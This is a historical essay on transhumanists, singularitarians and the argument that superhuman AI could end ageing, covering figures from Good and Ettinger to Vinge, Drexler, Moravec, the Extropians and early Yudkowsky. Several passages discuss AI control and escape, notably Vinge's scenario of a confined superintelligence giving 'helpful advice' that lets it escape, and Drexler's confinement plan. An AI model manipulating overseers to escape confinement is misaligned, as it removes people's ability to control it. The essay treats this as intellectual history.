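# Transhumanists, Singularitarians and the Link Between Artificial General Intelligence and Life Extension

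## Terms, people and the basic argument

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing. From the 1960s, a small number of writers combined this aim with a prediction that machines would one day exceed human intelligence, take over scientific research, and so end ageing and involuntary death. Many of these writers belonged to groups that shared members, mailing lists and conferences. The best-known groups were the Extropians, who were mostly libertarian and formed around the philosopher Max More's magazine from 1988, and the singularitarians, who expected greater-than-human intelligence and in some cases tried to build it. Many of the early arguments that AI could destroy humanity came from the same circles.

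### Terms

Ageing entered the definition of transhumanism early. More recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that in 1990 he used the word for philosophies of life that seek to carry intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology. The Transhumanist FAQ of 2003 was more specific and included technologies "to eliminate aging" in its definition.

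Life extension means lengthening human life well beyond its present span by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Cryonics means preserving legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), describes two methods: replacing parts of the brain over time, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer.

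Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of ability of a human mind. There is no exact test for it. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini define it as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers's rough measure in *The Singularity* (2010) is an intellect at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

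### Three meanings of "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers used the word in different ways, and Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Most of them fit one of three groups that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already distinguished.

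**Accelerating change** is the claim that technology helps to make better technology, so the pace of change rises. The stronger version is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an **intelligence explosion** in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same. Chalmers reduces the argument to three premises: there will be AI at human level, it will soon lead to AI above human level, and that will soon lead to superintelligence. Each premise holds only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents it.

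Chalmers separately describes a related "speed explosion". He supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would pass every finite limit within four years if physics allowed it.

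Sandberg gives an equation that shows how steady acceleration differs from an explosion. Let X be the stock of knowledge, g a positive constant and φ a measure of how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially forever and no point on the curve is special. If φ exceeds 1 even slightly, X becomes infinite after a finite time of 1 / (g(φ − 1)X₀^(φ−1)), where X₀ is the starting stock. Nothing real becomes infinite, and Sandberg treats such a result as a sign that some factor outside the model will take over near that date. Whether φ exceeds 1 for AI research may depend on how much of the work machines can do. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs chip production as well. The software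 loop has the shortest delays.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge describes the singularity as a **prediction horizon**, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". We could not know what a far more intelligent being would do unless we were as intelligent as it is. Vinge had introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 article, so this is its original technical sense.

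Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims support one another while the strong versions conflict. Extrapolating today's hardware trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that the future stays predictable and that the smarter minds don't change the pace of progress. The conflict matters a good deal for life extension. If progress accelerates smoothly, a person can estimate when a cure for ageing will come and plan to be alive for it. In an intelligence explosion, any cure would come suddenly and depend on the machine's goals. If there is a true prediction horizon, nobody can promise a cure beyond it.

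People still use the word "singularity" in different senses in 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained as AI reaching the point where it can improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. His lecture, printed as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), quotes Vinge, but it describes AI sharply speeding up science and makes predictions about it.

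### The argument from AI to longer life

Ben Goertzel, in *AIs, Superflies, and the Path to Immortality* (2010), comes close to stating the whole argument in one place. Goertzel is an AI researcher, and he wrote the essay a month after a sudden brain infection killed his fourteen-year-old nephew. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Ageing is a physical process.
2. Medicine could in principle repair it.
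3. The repair is too complex for human scientists working without help.
4. Machines smarter than people would do the science fast.
5. So a person who lives until such machines arrive may live very much longer.

Hardly anyone in the later disputes denies that ageing is physical, but whether it can be repaired is more contested. Goertzel expects people one day to understand the body as completely, for practical purposes, as they now understand a car engine. When he asked a table of geneticists in 2005 how long that would take, their answers ranged from fifty years to thousands. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life for each year lived. Biologists who reject it mostly dispute step 2, or at least the idea that repair could come soon enough to help people now alive.

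Goertzel's evidence concerns step 3. His company Biomind used AI to study fruit flies that the biologist Michael Rose had bred over decades to live about four times as long as ordinary ones. The long-lived flies differed from ordinary flies in a very large number of genes and networks. Goertzel concluded that a thorough cure has to deal with the whole system, and that people are bad at understanding such systems intuitively. The flies don't quite establish this, because although selective breeding lengthened their lives through many coordinated changes, a cruder treatment might achieve a similar result.

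The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey proposes a cruder route. He sorts the damage of ageing into seven categories and suggests a remedy for each, without waiting for a full understanding of the body. Fight Aging!'s *Artificial Intelligence and Engineered Longevity* (2010), a direct reply to Goertzel, draws on this programme to argue that the limiting factor is money. It estimates that fully funded research could yield meaningful therapies in twenty to thirty years by extending existing biotechnology. Because it expects strong AI to take a few decades too, it concludes that putting AI first would gain little. The forecast is hard to check because it depends on full funding.

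If step 3 is false, the case for longer life still holds, because machines might do the work sooner than people would. But it no longer supports the advice that Goertzel and others drew from it, that someone who wants to end ageing should work on AI instead of biology.

Disputes about step 4 are of two kinds, one of which is about speed. Goertzel imagines an "Artificial Biologist" that takes in all available biological data at once and detects patterns in it as easily as people take in a landscape. In an interview excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI* (2011), he asked de Grey how much a version of this system, with the general intelligence of a great scientist, would hasten the end of ageing. But such a system would need data, and a trial of a treatment for ageing can go no faster than the patients' bodies respond, however clever its designer. Kurzweil,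 in *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible* (2024), expects digital simulations to begin supplementing human trials by the end of the 2020s and eventually to replace them. His timetable depends heavily on this. The futurist David Wood, in Mindplex's *Solving Aging*, examines the underlying general assumption that the best way to solve any major problem is to create general intelligence first, and notes that this assumption is already changing investments and careers.

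The other kind of dispute is about control. Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but he added a proviso, that it must be docile enough to explain how people can control it. Sandberg and Chalmers both quote the sentence without the proviso. Vinge includes the proviso but doubts that it can hold, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good was hopeful, and wrote in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building the machine early. Everyone who later argued that AI might kill the people it was supposed to cure was disputing step 4 over control. Goertzel's quarrel with the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit founded in 2000 around Yudkowsky's work, was also a dispute of this kind.

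Step 5 depends on when advanced AI arrives. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chances before 2100 at better than even. The gaps between these estimates are small on the scale of human history, but they could determine whether someone aged fifty in 2010 lives to see such AI, which is why critics of the movement have spent so much effort on its forecasts.

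Some advocates address the problem of timing by dividing the wait for advanced AI into stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017) proposes that existing narrow AI could keep people alive until more advanced AI arrives, by finding drug combinations that slow ageing and better ways to measure it. Goertzel similarly says he would gladly take a drug that added five or fifteen years to his life, because biologists might solve ageing in the meantime.

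Two further disputes do not challenge any of the five steps. In the first, critics reject the goal because they think very long lives would be bad for people or for society. The second, over whether people will die because AI is delayed, starts from the conclusion of the five steps and concerns how much danger people alive today should accept to get AI sooner.

### Repairing the body or leaving it

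The numbered argument is about repairing the body, but transhumanists also propose uploading, which does not require a cure for ageing. The argument for uploading replaces the first two steps with the claims that a mind is a physical process and that some other physical system could continue it.

Max More reports that most transhumanists accept this because of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything that can play the role can have the state. If synthetic parts gradually replaced a person's neurons and did the same work, the same mind might persist. Kurzweil goes further and holds that a person's identity lies in a particular arrangement of information, which copying preserves. Chalmers argues that a system with the same internal computational structure as a human brain would also be conscious, but whether the upload would be the same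 person is a separate question. Repairing a patient's liver raises no such doubt about identity, which is the main philosophical difference between the routes.

Kurzweil combines the two routes in a sequence of four "bridges": healthy habits, AI-guided biotechnology in the 2020s, microscopic robots that repair cells in the 2030s, and backup copies of the mind in the 2040s. Goertzel is less sure of the order. He names uploading as one approach but says it is unclear how fast it will develop, and he points out that some people are attached to their bodies and just want them free of disease. Cryonics is a fallback under either route for anyone who dies too early.

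### Kurzweil and Goertzel

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who works at Google and has written the movement's most widely read books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially. He expects the singularity, which he understands as a merger of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s. In Fortune, he predicts that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach longevity escape velocity around 2030.

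Ben Goertzel builds AI systems and organises the field. Lex Fridman introduces him on his podcast (*Ben Goertzel*, 2020) as the founder of SingularityNET, the designer of the OpenCog AI framework and a former director of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' site, acknowledges that he did much to popularise the term AGI. In the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong artificial intelligence pioneer on immortality, the age of robots*, he says that he has arranged for a facility in Arizona to freeze his body if he dies, and that the best way to cure ageing before then would be to build a superhuman thinking machine and let it find the answer.

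### How the groups overlapped

"Singularitarian" can mean anyone who expects the singularity, and Goertzel applies the term to himself. Yudkowsky reserved it for people who work to bring the singularity about for everyone's benefit. The timeline includes both kinds of Singularitarian, along with the Extropians and the organisations that later spoke for transhumanism as a whole.

| Years | Extropians | Singularitarians | Wider transhumanist organisations |
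|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1990 | More's magazine (1988); first Principles of Extropy (1990) | Vinge's first article on the singularity (1983) | |
| 1991–1997 | Extro-1 conference (mid-1990s) | Vinge's NASA paper (1993); Yudkowsky's "Staring at the Singularity" (1996) | |
| 1998–2004 | Current version of the Principles (2003) | Singularity Institute (2000) | World Transhumanist Association (1998); Transhumanist FAQ revised (2003) |
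| 2005–2012 | Extropy Institute closes (2006) | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005); Singularity Summits (2006–2012) | The Association takes the name Humanity+ (2008); H+ Summits |

Many names appear in more than one column. Goertzel, for example, wrote a 2010 essay for the magazine of Humanity+ that quoted a post from the Singularity email list and recommended de Grey's conferences on ageing along with Humanity+'s own summit. That year, Fight Aging! also noted a "fair overlap" between transhumanists, longevity advocates and advocates of strong AI, and asked why people so eager to end ageing were working mainly on AI.

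## From cryonics to the Extropians, 1962 to 1999

Writers proposed to defeat death through science long before anyone built a computer. The Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, wanted to unite humanity and conquer death by scientific means, and Literary Hub describes him as an early transhumanist. In Britain, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people healthier and smarter, and J. D. Bernal speculated in 1929 about bionic implants and colonies in space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957 for the belief that humanity as a whole could transcend itself. The hope that machines would do the scientific work grew out of two separate ideas in the 1960s, freezing the dead and building machines that design better machines.

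### Freezing the dead

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, launched cryonics with *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he printed privately in 1962 and published commercially in 1964. According to Lepore's *The Iceman*, Ettinger dated his interest in immortality to 1931, when he read the science fiction story "The Jameson Satellite". In the story, a dead professor's body orbits the Earth for millions of years until travellers with mechanical bodies find it and revive his brain.

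Ettinger argued that chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature, so a frozen body hardly changes, while medicine keeps improving. A patient who can't be saved today could wait in liquid nitrogen until doctors can repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death. Ettinger wanted patients rejuvenated as well as revived. "If we die old, we want to be made young," he said in remarks that Vice quotes. His plan required present technology only to prevent further decay, and left everything else, including a cure for ageing, to technology that doesn't exist yet.

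Freezing harms cells on a massive scale because ice crystals form in the body. Ettinger had expected scientists with better credentials to take up the idea soon, as Biostasis recounts, but cryonics stayed with a small group of enthusiasts, and two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Lepore reports the further objection that even if scientists could undo the harm of freezing and thawing, they would have, at best, a cadaver. Ettinger's argument accounts for this, but only by requiring future technology to repair the cause of death as well.

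He had some idea of what that technology might look like. He thought it was only a matter of time until computers could "really think", and he imagined huge surgical machines restoring frozen brains cell by cell over decades or centuries. But he had no account of how anyone could build them.

### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that there would be an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He expected people to then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

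Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good connected the explosion to medicine. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but only a small further increase in cost would be needed to reach "the level of the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would then make "giant strides every month", and Good expected the elimination of disease to cause overpopulation. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

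This is recognisably the later argument that AI will cure ageing, except that Good wrote about disease and didn't mention ageing. An editor of the volume added a note after the essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research, but biologists have since made much the same point about ageing.

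Good's better-known paper of 1965 includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This is partly circular, since people would need some control over the machine before they could trust its advice. In 1962 he had also proposed a political safeguard, a single machine under the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves to each other.

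Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that such a machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make it redundant. He meant the survival of the species, and did not suggest that any individual reader might live to benefit from it.

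### Feinberg joins the goals

Gerald Feinberg, a theoretical physicist at Columbia University, brought the two subjects together, starting with freezing. In *Physics and life prolongation*, published in Physics Today, Feinberg (1966) wrote that better methods of cold storage could let dying people benefit from future medical progress. He noted that experiments had succeeded with cells and lower animals but that many problems remained.

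Some of the readers who wrote in were less concerned with whether freezing would work than with whether anyone should do it. They asked about overpopulation, the food supply and where all the frozen people would go. According to the historian Patrick McCray's *Physics at the Frozen Fringe* (2015), Feinberg replied in March 1967 that the proposal was feasible, and that the harder task was for the human race to decide "what goals it wishes to accomplish".

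That became the subject of his book *The Prometheus Project* (1968). *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021), an appreciation by a fellow physicist, calls it one of the first serious examinations of AI and genetic engineering outside science fiction. According to Silverstein's *Conquista da morte*, one of the book's main themes was a national effort to conquer death, modelled on the Moon programme. Goertzel, who read the book as a boy, told Lex Fridman that Feinberg also predicted molecular machines, superhuman thinking machines and the end of ageing within decades.

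Feinberg wanted a worldwide democratic process to choose humanity's long-term goals before the technologies arrived. *The need for long-range goals*, the physicist Lewis Branscomb's review in Physics Today, stressed that Feinberg saw this as urgent and wanted the decision made before people misapplied the power of science to change human beings. Feinberg's book linked thinking machines and the end of ageing mainly as things humanity would soon have to make choices about. An account of how one might lead to the other came almost twenty years later.

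### Drexler's route from computers to frozen patients

The engineer Eric Drexler supplied that account in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book-length treatment of molecular manufacturing, which means building things by placing individual molecules. His route from computers to cryonics patients has four stages:

1. Computers take over more and more of engineering design. Drexler separated "technical" AI, which solves engineering problems, from "social" AI, which deals with people. A design program doesn't need to hold a conversation or understand human feelings, so it could become very powerful without resembling a person.
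2. Engineers build assemblers, molecular machines that bring reactive molecules together in chosen positions and so build objects almost atom by atom. An assembler could also make more assemblers, which would make very large numbers of them cheap.
3. Assemblers build cell repair machines. These would travel along the capillaries, enter living cells, examine the structures inside and, under the direction of tiny computers, put damaged molecules right.
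4. Doctors use the same machines on cryonics patients. The machines would repair the damage in the cold, before the body's chemistry restarted, and would then deal with the disease and the ageing that had brought the patient there.

The third stage treats ageing as a problem of misplaced atoms. Healthy and diseased tissue contain much the same elements in different arrangements, so a machine that could rearrange molecules freely could in principle turn one into the other. The foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* lists the ability to "reverse the ravages of age" among the results. It also describes a feedback between the stages, in which people could assemble huge numbers of molecular parts into intelligent machines, which could presumably design better parts.

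Cryonicists saw the value of Drexler's ideas even before his book came out. In 1985 *Cryonics*, the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, called molecular engineering "critical to the success of cryonics", and its December issue carried an article on cell repair machines. Drexler supplied a design for the rescuing technology that physicists and chemists could examine, whereas Ettinger had said almost nothing about how it would work.

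The computer scientist Ralph Merkle later used this to make the case for cryonics more testable. He argued that because the laws of physics and chemistry that govern biological structures are well understood, it should be possible to work out now whether a future technology could repair frozen tissue. This is a fair way to put the question, but a favourable answer would only show that physics permits the repair, not that anyone will develop the machines or that a particular frozen brain still holds the information needed for the repair.

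Drexler's second stage drew the most criticism. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley maintained that non-biological assemblers were impossible. Bostrom, who was sympathetic, wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. But he conceded that although governments and companies were by then spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, little of the work resembled assemblers. Without assemblers, a design program might still help to find new drugs, but it would have no obvious way to revive a frozen patient.

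In the book that gave cryonics a mechanism, Drexler also wrote that he expected machines of superhuman intelligence and regarded them as a threat. He proposed an early plan for controlling them, which was to confine them so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology.

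### Moravec and the gradual transfer of a mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed leaving the body altogether. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes an uploading procedure that keeps the patient awake throughout. This is meant to answer the natural objection that a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient and leaves a copy behind.

A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull under local anaesthetic, which is enough because the brain has no pain receptors. Sensors in the surgeon's hand map the outermost layer of brain tissue and record how its neurons behave, and a computer builds a simulation of that layer. The surgeon corrects the simulation until its signals match those of the real neurons. The patient can then press a button that temporarily replaces the tissue with the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent,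 removes the layer and starts on the one beneath. In the end the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

The argument is that no single step seems to kill the patient, and a person who survives every step survives the operation. A critic can answer that small losses may add up. The button doesn't settle the matter either, because a perfect simulation would make the patient report that nothing had changed whether or not that was true. The report comes from the same network of signals that the simulation reproduces. Moravec's procedure is most persuasive to people who already believe that the pattern of activity in a brain is what matters for survival.

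Uploading also depends on instruments like Drexler's. Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* points out that hopes of uploading usually rest on nanobots that can read the state of a brain, an unproven technology. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected a first generation of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, with computing power that he compared to a reptile's brain.

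### The Extropians

By the late 1980s, someone who hoped to avoid death could read about freezing, cell repair and uploading, and about the machines that might make them work. But the people interested in these subjects belonged to separate groups for cryonics, life extension, space settlement and science fiction. The Extropians brought many of these people together.

Max More had moved to California from Britain and changed his name from Max O'Connor, to remind himself, he said, always to improve. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, which ran conferences and an email list. Bostrom thinks the list was perhaps the most important part, because many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Its regulars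 included Anders Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney. Bostrom says the posts varied in quality, but he thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print.

The group's public image was less scholarly. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* describes the early members as "technophilic counterculturists clustered in a hot tub". The best evidence of their beliefs is the statement of principles that More revised every few years. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) is version 3.0 of that statement and differs somewhat in emphasis from version 2.6, published in 1995.

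| Subject | Version 2.6 (1995) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | "An unlimited lifespan"; elsewhere "immortality" | "An indefinite lifespan" |
| Ways to survive | Research on ageing, "biostasis" (which includes cryonics) and uploading | Research on ageing and ways of extending vitality |
| The singularity | Some members expect one | No mention |
| Intelligent machines | People will merge with their technology | People will integrate their technology into themselves |
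| Politics | "Spontaneous Order", based on the free market | "Open Society", compatible with many kinds of social order |

The 1998 version is more cautious on nearly every point. In it, More wrote that the document deliberately specified no particular beliefs, technologies or conclusions, which probably explains why it no longer mentions uploading or the singularity. Life extension remained an aim, and the opening still challenges "the inevitability of aging and death". Neither version gives AI a special role in reaching that aim, and AI appears in a list of more than a dozen technologies, alongside genetic engineering, virtual reality and nanotechnology. The Extropians were optimistic about technology broadly, and most of that optimism did not depend on any single machine.

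The reading lists in both versions include two works on cryonics, Ettinger's book and an introduction from Alcor, as well as *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children*. Many Extropians saw freezing as a practical arrangement in case the other technologies came too late. More later became Alcor's chief executive.

The reading lists also include Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without government. In 1995 More described history as moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of power shared among independent agents and coordinated by markets. He rejected central control by experts because he thought no group of them could understand a whole economy. The principles also included a right to experiment on oneself and to judge the risks without state interference, which tied the politics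 directly to longevity.

Feinberg had wanted humanity to agree on its goals before it used the new technologies. The Extropians of 1995 saw no need for agreement and expected better results from many people trying different things. That approach suits a drug or implant whose risks fall mainly on the user much better than it suits a machine that could affect everyone. This difficulty became more pressing as members of the list began to argue about superintelligence.

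Not every transhumanist shared the libertarian outlook. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was intended for people across the political spectrum and became the more liberal branch of the movement. Bostrom recalls that they also wanted transhumanism to be more academically respectable and free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in the earlier groups. Pearce himself wanted to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. The two branches remained on working terms, and Max More was among the more than fifty people who commented on drafts of the Association's FAQ.

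### Vinge's paper and the debate of 1998

By then Vernor Vinge had written the central text in the argument about superintelligence. In March 1993 he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by his estimate between 2005 and 2030, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". His paper describes several possible routes. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain, might also produce superhuman intelligence.

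Vinge didn't think governments could prevent the Singularity. He argued that advances in automation bring such an economic and military advantage that a law against them would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also rejected Drexler's plan to confine the machines. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules tight enough to work would make it less capable than its rivals, and human competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

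He thought human extinction was possible and suggested there might be worse outcomes, by analogy with how people treat animals. He was less certain that the singularity would happen at all. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and progress could level off before any machine became conscious.

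The paper also contains an unusual warning for people who hoped to live forever. Vinge wrote that, in the best case, people could achieve immortality, or at least live as long as the universe could support them. But after a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To live indefinitely, the mind would have to grow, and it might eventually feel little in common with the person it had been. A cure for ageing would keep the body alive but would not solve this problem. Vinge gives no evidence for the figure of a few thousand years, and an advocate of longer life could reply that most people would gladly accept the problem in exchange for the extra time.

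In 1998 Hanson tried to test these claims properly. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted a selection of the comments.

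Hanson argued against the idea of runaway improvement. An engineer might repeatedly redesign its own mind to be one per cent smarter, but its intelligence would explode only if each improvement were no harder to find than the last. People tend to make the easy improvements first. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for decades, and computers had made engineers far more productive, yet chips were not improving any faster, because the design problems had also become harder.

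Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that computers would one day match human intelligence, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would quickly follow, or that it would transform the world overnight. Even a very fast mind would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and secure money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Trials of treatments for ageing face the same limits. He granted that the delay would be shorter if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first.

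Bostrom criticized the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. If that were true, he argued, people would have no reason to try to influence the outcome. He thought it likely that a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it, and that it would not rebel merely because it was intelligent. For example, he imagined one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found it hard to see why anyone would build such a thing, and believed that only a serious mistake would give a machine values nobody intended. Within a few years, that possible mistake became a main concern of the people working on AI risk.

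Vinge's replies disappointed Hanson. Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress it produced would be harder to understand than any before. He ranked a very fast takeoff first among the possible outcomes. Second was the possibility that people would never learn to manage complex software, so no singularity would come. Hanson concluded that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed but wouldn't defend them in detail. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, the list's strongest believer in a sudden singularity, named Moravec and Drexler as allies, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity* why so many people could agree on a view when no one had published a coherent analysis of it. The complaint was reasonable, since Good and Vinge had each given a few pages to the explosion itself and neither had modelled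 how fast it would go.

Goertzel, who took part in these circles in the 1990s, later recalled a split underlying the technical arguments. Most people he knew there expected to upgrade themselves and thought upgraded humans would stay in charge. A minority thought machines would far surpass even upgraded humans. Documents from the time fit his memory fairly well. Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines, and his principles describe intelligent technology as something people would absorb. Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would prove the safer path but ended up unsure, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly and a newly built mind might be kinder.

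The majority saw a longer life as a way to be around for the technology and keep improving along with it. But if the minority was right, a person who survived until the machines arrived would live on only if the machines allowed it.

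## The first singularitarians and their turn to AI safety, 1996 to 2004

Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the minority who expected machines to far surpass even upgraded humans, and at first he wanted this to happen as soon as possible. In the late 1990s he set out to bring about the singularity instead of just predicting it. By 2004 he believed that the machine he had first proposed would have killed everyone, and he was trying to figure out how to build a safe one.

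As a child he had planned to work on nanotechnology, but he took up the idea as a teenager. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that human history would reach "a kind of singularity". He decided at once that Vinge was right and that he had found his life's work. He wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity" within months, in 1996.

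### From believer to activist

According to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky later founded, the Extropian Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. An early definition covered anyone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian more strictly, as someone who thinks that people should use technology to create greater-than-human intelligence "and works to that end".

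Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a private mailing list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". He admired the Extropians' list but repeated three complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. He vetted every applicant, though he expected to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest. He also barred debate about ethics and about whether a future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted such debate back to the Extropians. This suited a list about practical projects, but it also kept members from discussing the questions that later made him stop trying to hasten the singularity.

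Yudkowsky dated the Principles 1 January 2000 and revised them in April 2001. Four of the nine are definitional, so anyone who rejects one of those four is not a singularitarian. Under "Singularity", members may picture the event in almost any way, from very fast economic growth that ends poverty to the conversion of the whole planet into computers. Yudkowsky thought the practical work would be much the same either way. "Activism" is the duty to work for the event. He rated someone who helps when a chance comes along at 25 per cent, someone who looks for chances at 50, and someone who plans and creates them at 80. "Ultratechnology" rules out supernatural means. Members may privately hope that the singularity will fulfil a prophecy, but they must not let the prophecy influence the engineering.

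Yudkowsky's requirement of "globalism" meant that singularitarians had to accept the same fate as everyone else. Someone who expected the first uploaded person to win control of everything, and wanted to be that person, was in his terms a posthumanist, not a singularitarian. He did not demand altruism, because he knew that several transhumanist philosophies rested on self-interest. A singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood" if he believed godhood was open to everyone.

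The other five principles are descriptive. They record what most singularitarians thought, and a member could give up any of them:

- "Apotheosis" is the hope of endless life and endless growth for every human being.
- "Solidarity" is the belief that creating the singularity quickly is humanity's best chance of survival.
- "Intelligence" is respect for greater minds, on the ground that they would find arguments no human has thought of. Yudkowsky compared people today with Neanderthals, who could not have followed a modern debate.
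- "Independence" means that each member pursues the singularity as a personal goal and answers to no leader. When someone proposed in 2000 to rename the believers "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult," and told him to read this principle.
- "Nonsuppression" rules out attempts to ban or sabotage other people's technologies.

Nonsuppression is the most surprising of these, because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a short global war and still opposed regulating it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He also feared that a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to laws against AI. Some transhumanists feared AI as much as he feared nanotechnology, so a campaign by either side to suppress the technology it feared would turn transhumanists against one another.

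### The Plan to Singularity

On the same New Year's Day, Yudkowsky released a much longer document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). In the announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". The aim was a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can set off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. In the longer document, he tried to work out who would write the code and who would pay for it.

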